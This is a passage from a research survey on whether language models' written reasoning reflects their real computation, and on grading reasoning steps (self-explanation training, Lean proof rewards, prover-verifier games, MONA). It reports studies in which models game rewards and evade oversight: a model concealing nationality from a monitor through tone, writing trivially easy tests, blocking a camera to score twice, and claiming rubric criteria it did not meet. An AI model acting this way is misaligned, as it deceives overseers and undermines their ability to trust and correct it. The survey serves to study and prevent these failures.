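The model's mistakes would help the method distinguish steps that match the model's computation from steps that don't. If Qwen3-4B rounds a noisy estimate of each carry, as Wen and colleagues propose, a chain of thought that mentioned the rounding would help a simulator predict which sums the model gets wrong, while one that said "I carried the 1" would not.

### Training models to report experiments on themselves

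Researchers can avoid relying on behaviour by experimenting on the network and training a model to state the result. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for three kinds of question:

- What kind of input makes a given internal feature active?
- If activity from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the activity at one place in "Paris is the capital of", does the answer change, and to what?
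- If a hint is removed from a multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what?

Existing interpretability tools supplied the answers, and the model learned to imitate them. For the first two questions, it received the relevant internal activity as an extra token in its input. The scores below are the share of explanations of Qwen3-8B that matched the experiment exactly:

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
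|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training helped, and the model learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it. Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to the model's privileged access to its own workings. But similarity between the models may be enough to explain it, since the closely related Llama-3-8B described features of Llama-3.1-8B just as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The trained model also explains its fixed, original version rather than the version produced by training.

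None of the three questions covers a whole algorithm. *Position* (2026), which classifies work on self-description, gives similar examples for internal mechanisms: what one feature responds to, or why one intervention changed an output. A report of Haiku's method would have to connect several such facts in the right order.

Reports can also be accurate without depending on the values they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report quantities such as how active a particular neuron had been on a particular word. After ordinary training on correct values, the reports correlated strongly with the actual values. The researchers then set the neuron to a different value while the model was running. For neurons in later layers, the reports no longer tracked the value unless the word came right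 at the end of the text. The models had learned to infer the activity from other clues, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

Their remedy is to train on altered values too, with the loss

L = w × L_natural + (1 − w) × L_altered + β × L_drift

The first two terms penalise wrong reports of natural and altered values, and the third limits how far the model's predictions of ordinary text can drift from the original model's. This training greatly improved reports of altered values without making reports of natural values worse. It also improved reports of natural values on unfamiliar text, where the old clues were less reliable. The improvement carried over to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers outside the training set, so a model would need training on each part of the network it had to describe.

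Other work supports checking where a report comes from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for reports that match behaviour and arise from the process they describe, and tests for a shared mechanism in 32 pairs of models. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that interventions which changed a trained model's behaviour also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Its experiments concern the influence of cues, and nobody has yet shown the same for a multi-step calculation.

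### What "I carried the 1" would have to predict

To score a claim about an algorithm, a grader could turn it into predictions about interventions and check how many come true. The choice of intervention matters a great deal. When Anthropic's researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98. That fits the two paths, but it also fits carrying, because the ones would then be 9 + 9 and would still produce a carry of 1. A better test would remove the need to carry. Suppose researchers could make the network treat the last digit of 59 as 0 while leaving its sense of the number's size alone:

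| Intervention | Answer if the network carries | Answer if it uses two paths |
|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" becomes "ends in 9" | 98 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" becomes "ends in 0" | 86 | 96 |

In the second row, if the network carries, it adds 6 and 0, has nothing to carry, and gets 8 tens. If it uses two paths, its estimate of the total hasn't changed, so the tens digit should stay at 9, as it did when Haiku answered 98, and only the last digit should change. An answer of 96 would count strongly against the claim about carrying. The two predictions are ten apart, so the test could tolerate the small errors in the last digit that such interventions tend to cause. The test also doesn't require finding a carry inside the network, the step at which earlier tests on other models failed.

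Someone would still have to decide what each written step claims about the model's computation. "I carried the 1" could mean only that the total of the ones affected the tens digit, which is true of any correct method. The table uses a stricter reading, in which the tens digit depends on a separate value that the network computes from the last digits. The reading has to be fixed before it is used in a reward, or the model may learn to write steps too vague to fail any test.

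Rejecting the false claim also wouldn't teach Haiku to write a true one, because it may never produce one for the reward to reinforce. Researchers could supply true reports by rewriting explanations to fit the experiments, as Hase and Potts do for cues. But if a model adds all two-digit numbers in the same way, it could learn one stock sentence about estimates and last digits and attach it to every sum. The sentence would be true, but the model would still write it if its method changed. To prevent this, training would have to include cases where researchers disable the estimating path or the last-digit path, much as Tang and colleagues include cases with altered neurons.

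### When training can change what the test measures

When a reward is based on internal activity, a model can improve its score by writing truer reports, or its activity can shift in ways that produce a better measurement. For instance, if the reward came from a probe for carrying, the network might develop a carry signal that the probe detects but the addition never uses. Causal tests are harder to satisfy in this way because the signal has to affect the answer, but wrong explanations of small networks have passed such tests.

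ProFIL avoids part of this problem by freezing the network that the probe reads. Parekh and Goyal relabelled solutions from before, during and after training, and the probe still separated theatre from other reasoning perfectly. It had been slightly less than perfect on held-out examples earlier, so the later samples may have been easier. But a frozen copy can't reflect changes in the method of the model being trained. Li and colleagues face a similar choice, because their experimental results come from a fixed model. Repeating the experiments as the model changes would keep the reward up to date, but it would also let the model adapt to the experiments.

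The tools for inspecting a model's computation also make errors. In the work of Li and colleagues, the trained model's descriptions predicted when features would be active slightly better than the reference descriptions. A grader that required a match with the references would have marked some of those better descriptions wrong. Gaps in what the tools can find are a worse problem than noise, because failing to find a carry doesn't prove that the network has none. If the reward counts a claim as false whenever the tools find no evidence for it, a model that really does carry will learn to deny it. Leaving such claims unscored seems safer, though it also leaves more of the report unchecked.

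The mutual-information reward and ProFIL also need far less computation than separate experiments on every claim in every solution would. The mutual-information reward reuses solutions that reinforcement learning has already sampled. ProFIL adds one forward pass through the frozen copy, which took about 319 milliseconds for a programming solution, compared with 533 for an update. Someone would also have to work out which experiments to run. A modest number of experiments may provide much of the benefit, since Li and colleagues found that training on 0.8% of the available features gave their model 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that once a model can explain itself, anyone can question it in an ordinary chat without access to its network, and the experiments could then serve as spot checks.

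### True reports that nobody can read

A perfectly accurate report of a model's computation might be useless to a person. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* says that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers by representing them as positions on circles with six different periods. A full report of how it computes 6 + 8 would therefore give a position on every circle and explain how the network combines them. Rewarding each confirmed detail would encourage reports like that, but rewarding only readability would lead the model to describe the schoolbook method again.

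The simulator in counterfactual simulation training offers a partial answer, because a report is rewarded only if another model can use it. But that model may be able to use text that people can't understand, and it may use reports of familiar methods more easily. A better rule might be to reward the simplest report whose predictions still differ from those of reports describing other methods. For example, "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" doesn't mention features or circles, but it predicts 96 where carrying predicts 86.

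## Judging the steps as an argument, whatever produced them

Comparing written steps with a network's computation takes a lot of work, and some readers don't need to do it. Mathematicians accept a proof by checking its lines, however its author found it. If a model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and then writes out the carrying, those steps are still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95.

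A reader can treat a written solution as testimony about how the model got its answer or as an argument for that answer. Testimony is worthless if it is false, but a reader can test an argument without knowing anything about the model. Yu and colleagues warn about steps that are easy to check but that the model did not rely on to reach its answer. Such steps are poor testimony, but they may still form a sound argument.

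### A proof that a machine can check

The case for ignoring the hidden method is clearest in formal mathematics. A proof in Lean consists of commands called tactics. Lean tracks what remains to be proved (the goal) and accepts a tactic only if the rules of logic allow the change the tactic makes. The proof below shows that the sum of two even numbers, a = 2m and b = 2n, is even. The two assumptions are called ha and hb.

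| Tactic | Effect | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| rw [ha, hb] | Replaces a with 2m and b with 2n | 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) |
| ring | Shows by ordinary algebra that both sides are equal | None left |

A model might have got the idea for a proof from a few examples, or from a circle of period 2 like the one in GPT-J. The result of checking the proof in Lean would be the same in either case, and fluent writing wouldn't make a bad proof pass. A person still has to read the theorem statement, because Lean can't check whether it is the one somebody wanted to prove.

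*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) turns these verdicts into rewards. The model receives one reward for the whole proof and others for individual tactics. The tactic rewards come directly from Lean rather than from a trained grader or the success rate of sampled continuations. Under a first-error rule, a mistake also counts against the tactics that follow it. This is probably the most reliable form of step grading, since "valid" has an exact meaning and the grader needs no access to the network.

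### Provers and verifiers

Most arguments are written in ordinary language, where no program can settle whether each line follows. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make such arguments easier to check. They wanted solutions that a reader could verify without considering how the model had reasoned.

Researchers at OpenAI trained a model only to get right answers to grade-school math problems. It became accurate, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than with solutions from the model before this training.

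The researchers then set up a game with three roles:

- The **helpful prover** earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **sneaky prover** earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **verifier**, a much smaller model, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

One model plays both provers, and its prompt tells it which role to take. In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, and the provers then train against the new verifier. With v as the verifier's score from 0 to 1, the game aims for two properties:

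- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solution z to every problem is right, and v(z) = 1.
- **Soundness:** v(z) = 0 for every wrong solution z that a similar model could write.

Neural networks can only approximate these. But over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes became subtler. The contractors found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often right. The researchers were surprised that training against a small model also helped people who were short of time.

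A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well, but training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

The helpful prover's solutions were more legible, but it never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

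Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax came from using one text as both the model's working memory and an explanation for readers. They suggested that one model could reason freely and a second rewrite the result. They also saw a safety benefit in not training the chain of thought itself to be readable.

Kim and Lee built a version of this by training a solver to get right answers, freezing it, and then training a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee think some of the difference may be because the single model couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

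Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, which theirs did 99.8% of the time. A translator could meet this standard even if it discarded the solver's reasoning and argued for the same answer in a different way. The translation therefore isn't evidence of how the solver worked, but this doesn't make it a worse argument.

### Rewarding rigorous proofs

The verifiers in these games learned from problems with known answers. A proof has no final number to compare with a key, so its grader has to assess the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score proofs 1 if they were rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its scores were to theirs.

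This meant the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score but justify it with a made-up flaw, much as a model can reach a right answer and invent the working. Shao and colleagues added a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. By the meta-verifier's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier checks whether a criticism is correct, not whether it led the verifier to its score, so it too judges the text as an argument.

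The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Apart from a check on formatting, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and q is the quality of its self-assessment. The formula gives the following rewards if q is 1 for an accurate assessment:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
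| Rigorous | Explains why it deserves a 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | Finds the flaw and gives a 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Claims a 1 | 0 |

Honesty pays here because the model is reporting on its proof, which the verifier can read, and not on its network.

With a large search that started from 64 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses a related approach for a much smaller model, with a grader that follows a detailed rubric. It calls the grade an outcome reward because it covers the finished proof. When the product is itself an argument, there is little difference between outcome and process supervision.

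Graders of ordinary prose are still easier to mislead than Lean. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in rubric-based training increasingly wrote that it had met the rubric while leaving out the required derivation. At step 600, all eight responses to 41.2% of the prompts got full marks, so the rubric could no longer rank them. A judge that had to quote supporting text for each point regraded suspicious responses.

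Even a careful judge can favour worse answers if its rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong judges to compare a model before and after training. The trained model won when the judges followed the rubric and lost when they assessed overall quality without it. The rubric gave credit for covering every point but did less to penalise wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance.

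### When the written reasons leave room for judgement

The premises and rules of a proof force its conclusion, but the reasons given for a forecast don't. Suppose a model predicts that a shop will miss its sales target because costs are rising and a competitor has opened nearby. Both reasons may be true, but someone could list equally true reasons for the opposite prediction. The forecast depends on how the model weighed the reasons, which its list doesn't show.

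A model might write that a fever, a cough and a shadow on the scan suggest pneumonia, when it actually chose that diagnosis because of a mark showing that the scan came from an intensive care unit. The written reasons are reasonable, and the patient may well have pneumonia, but a doctor would still want to know about the mark, especially before using the model at another hospital.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a loan experiment to show how an unstated reason can shape a text that looks acceptable. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%.

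After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model conveyed nationality through its tone. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. For an English applicant with identical finances, it emphasised how little money was left over. That was a fair remark about someone with $355 to spare, and nothing in the text connected it to nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions became much worse, which showed that it had been relying on nationality.

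The monitor's penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left it out. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. Leaving the steps ungraded therefore wouldn't guarantee that a model states its reasons.

### Approving actions in advance

Plans raise a further problem, because each step can look good even when an early one makes a later trick possible. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model write tests for a program and then write the program. The model earned a small reward if the tests were valid and correct, and a larger one if the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which a poor program could pass.

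Grading the steps separately didn't prevent this, because training also credited the test-writing with the reward that came later. For an action a in situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

r(s, a) + (expected rewards from all later steps)

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be. The action receives no reward from later outcomes, so writing easy tests brings no benefit unless the overseer thinks easy tests are a good idea. With the same step scores as before, MONA produced programs that did better on hidden tests but received less training reward. In the loan task, nationality stopped affecting the decisions.

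The third experiment was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirms from the released data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

Approval has to depend on whether the plan looks good beforehand. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen model later made, the trained model again used nationality.

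Holden Karnofsky's related version, as Byrnes reports it, also requires the AI to work in isolation, with no internet access or human contact, before it proposes a step. People audit some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each grade changes only how the AI thinks between one proposal and the next. The thinking can be inscrutable, because each proposal has to include the argument for its own usefulness.

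These methods cover some risks much better than others:

| Risk | What approval in advance does |
|---|---|
| A harmless-looking early step sets up a later trick | Stops training from rewarding the set-up |
| The AI gains money or influence in the real world and training reinforces this | Removes the reinforcement, because the grade comes before any real consequences |
| A single action looks better than it is | Nothing, unless the overseer notices |
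| The AI learns to persuade the overseer | Nothing, and training may encourage it |
| The AI has acquired harmful goals in some other way | Little, since it could still act on them |

A model could cheat in a single step by writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. They also say that MONA removes an incentive to cheat but doesn't guarantee that a model won't.

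MONA gives up strategies whose point the overseer can't see, including good ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve it in advance would probably have refused. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA only for much more capable future systems, not for those of early 2025.

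The results also depend on who approves the actions. In the grid-world experiment, which used a perfect overseer, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced that overseer with a trained one, the best agent still never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so this result is weak evidence of what a trained overseer could achieve.

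Even approval in advance can depend on what the AI says about itself. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing a lidar sensor proposes to buy a laser-safety standard for $225 because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The value of the purchase depends on whether the AI is really unsure. It might already know the answer and have learned that such proposals get good grades, so an auditor can't judge the proposal on knowledge of lasers alone.

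### Will the method work on the next input?

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that the process matters in itself. They hold that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or essay is only a trace of that activity. In their view, step grading checks the trace in more detail but does not check the activity.

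They judge a system by whether it shows seven features of human problem-solving, such as revising failed attempts, tolerating uncertainty and answering to other people. They don't require it to use the same algorithm as a person, which they consider neither attainable nor desirable, so a network that adds numbers by representing them as points on circles could still qualify. The standard doesn't measure reliability, since they accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher for a fuller process.

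One of their examples supports a more practical objection. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments, predicts behaviour on new tasks better than models designed for them. But it stops matching people's behaviour when slight changes in wording alter what a task means to people. In other tests, it often still predicted people's choices when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it wasn't using what the instructions meant and that good results on familiar inputs had concealed this.

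A sound argument can conceal the same kind of weakness, because it supports one answer and not the method that will produce the next. Suppose a model adds by making an estimate that is always 2% too low and then choosing the closest number with the right last digit. This rule of thumb is invented, though it resembles Haiku's two paths:

| Sum | Estimate | Last digit | Model's answer | Right answer |
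|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 93.1 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| 99 + 99 | 194.04 | 8 | 198 | 198 |
| 150 + 130 | 274.4 | 0 | 270 | 280 |
| 360 + 590 | 931 | 0 | 930 | 950 |

For two numbers from 0 to 99, the estimate is never off by more than 3.96, so the last digit is always enough to correct it. The model would get all 10,000 of these sums right, and it could write a correct schoolbook argument for each one. Once the total passes 250, the error is more than 5 and the model chooses the wrong number.

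This objection matters little to someone who checks a full argument for every answer. If the model gets 360 + 590 wrong, either its written steps lead to 950 and contradict its answer, or one of the steps is wrong. Lean users are in this position, because a weak hidden method means fewer finished proofs but doesn't make an accepted proof less certain. The objection does apply to people who check some answers and trust the rest. It also applies to forecasts, diagnoses and plans, where even a careful reader can't fully check the answer in advance.

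A true account of the method would help these people. "I estimated the total and then corrected the last digit" is a weaker argument for 95 than a schoolbook solution, but it would prompt a reader to ask how accurate the estimate is for larger numbers. Testing the model on larger numbers would also reveal the problem, if someone thought to do it.

The objection also applies to trained graders. Shao and colleagues' verifier is a neural network, and in the last two rounds of its training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But someone who relies on the verifier for an unfamiliar kind of proof is trusting its hidden method to keep working there, whereas Lean applies the same fixed rules to every proof.
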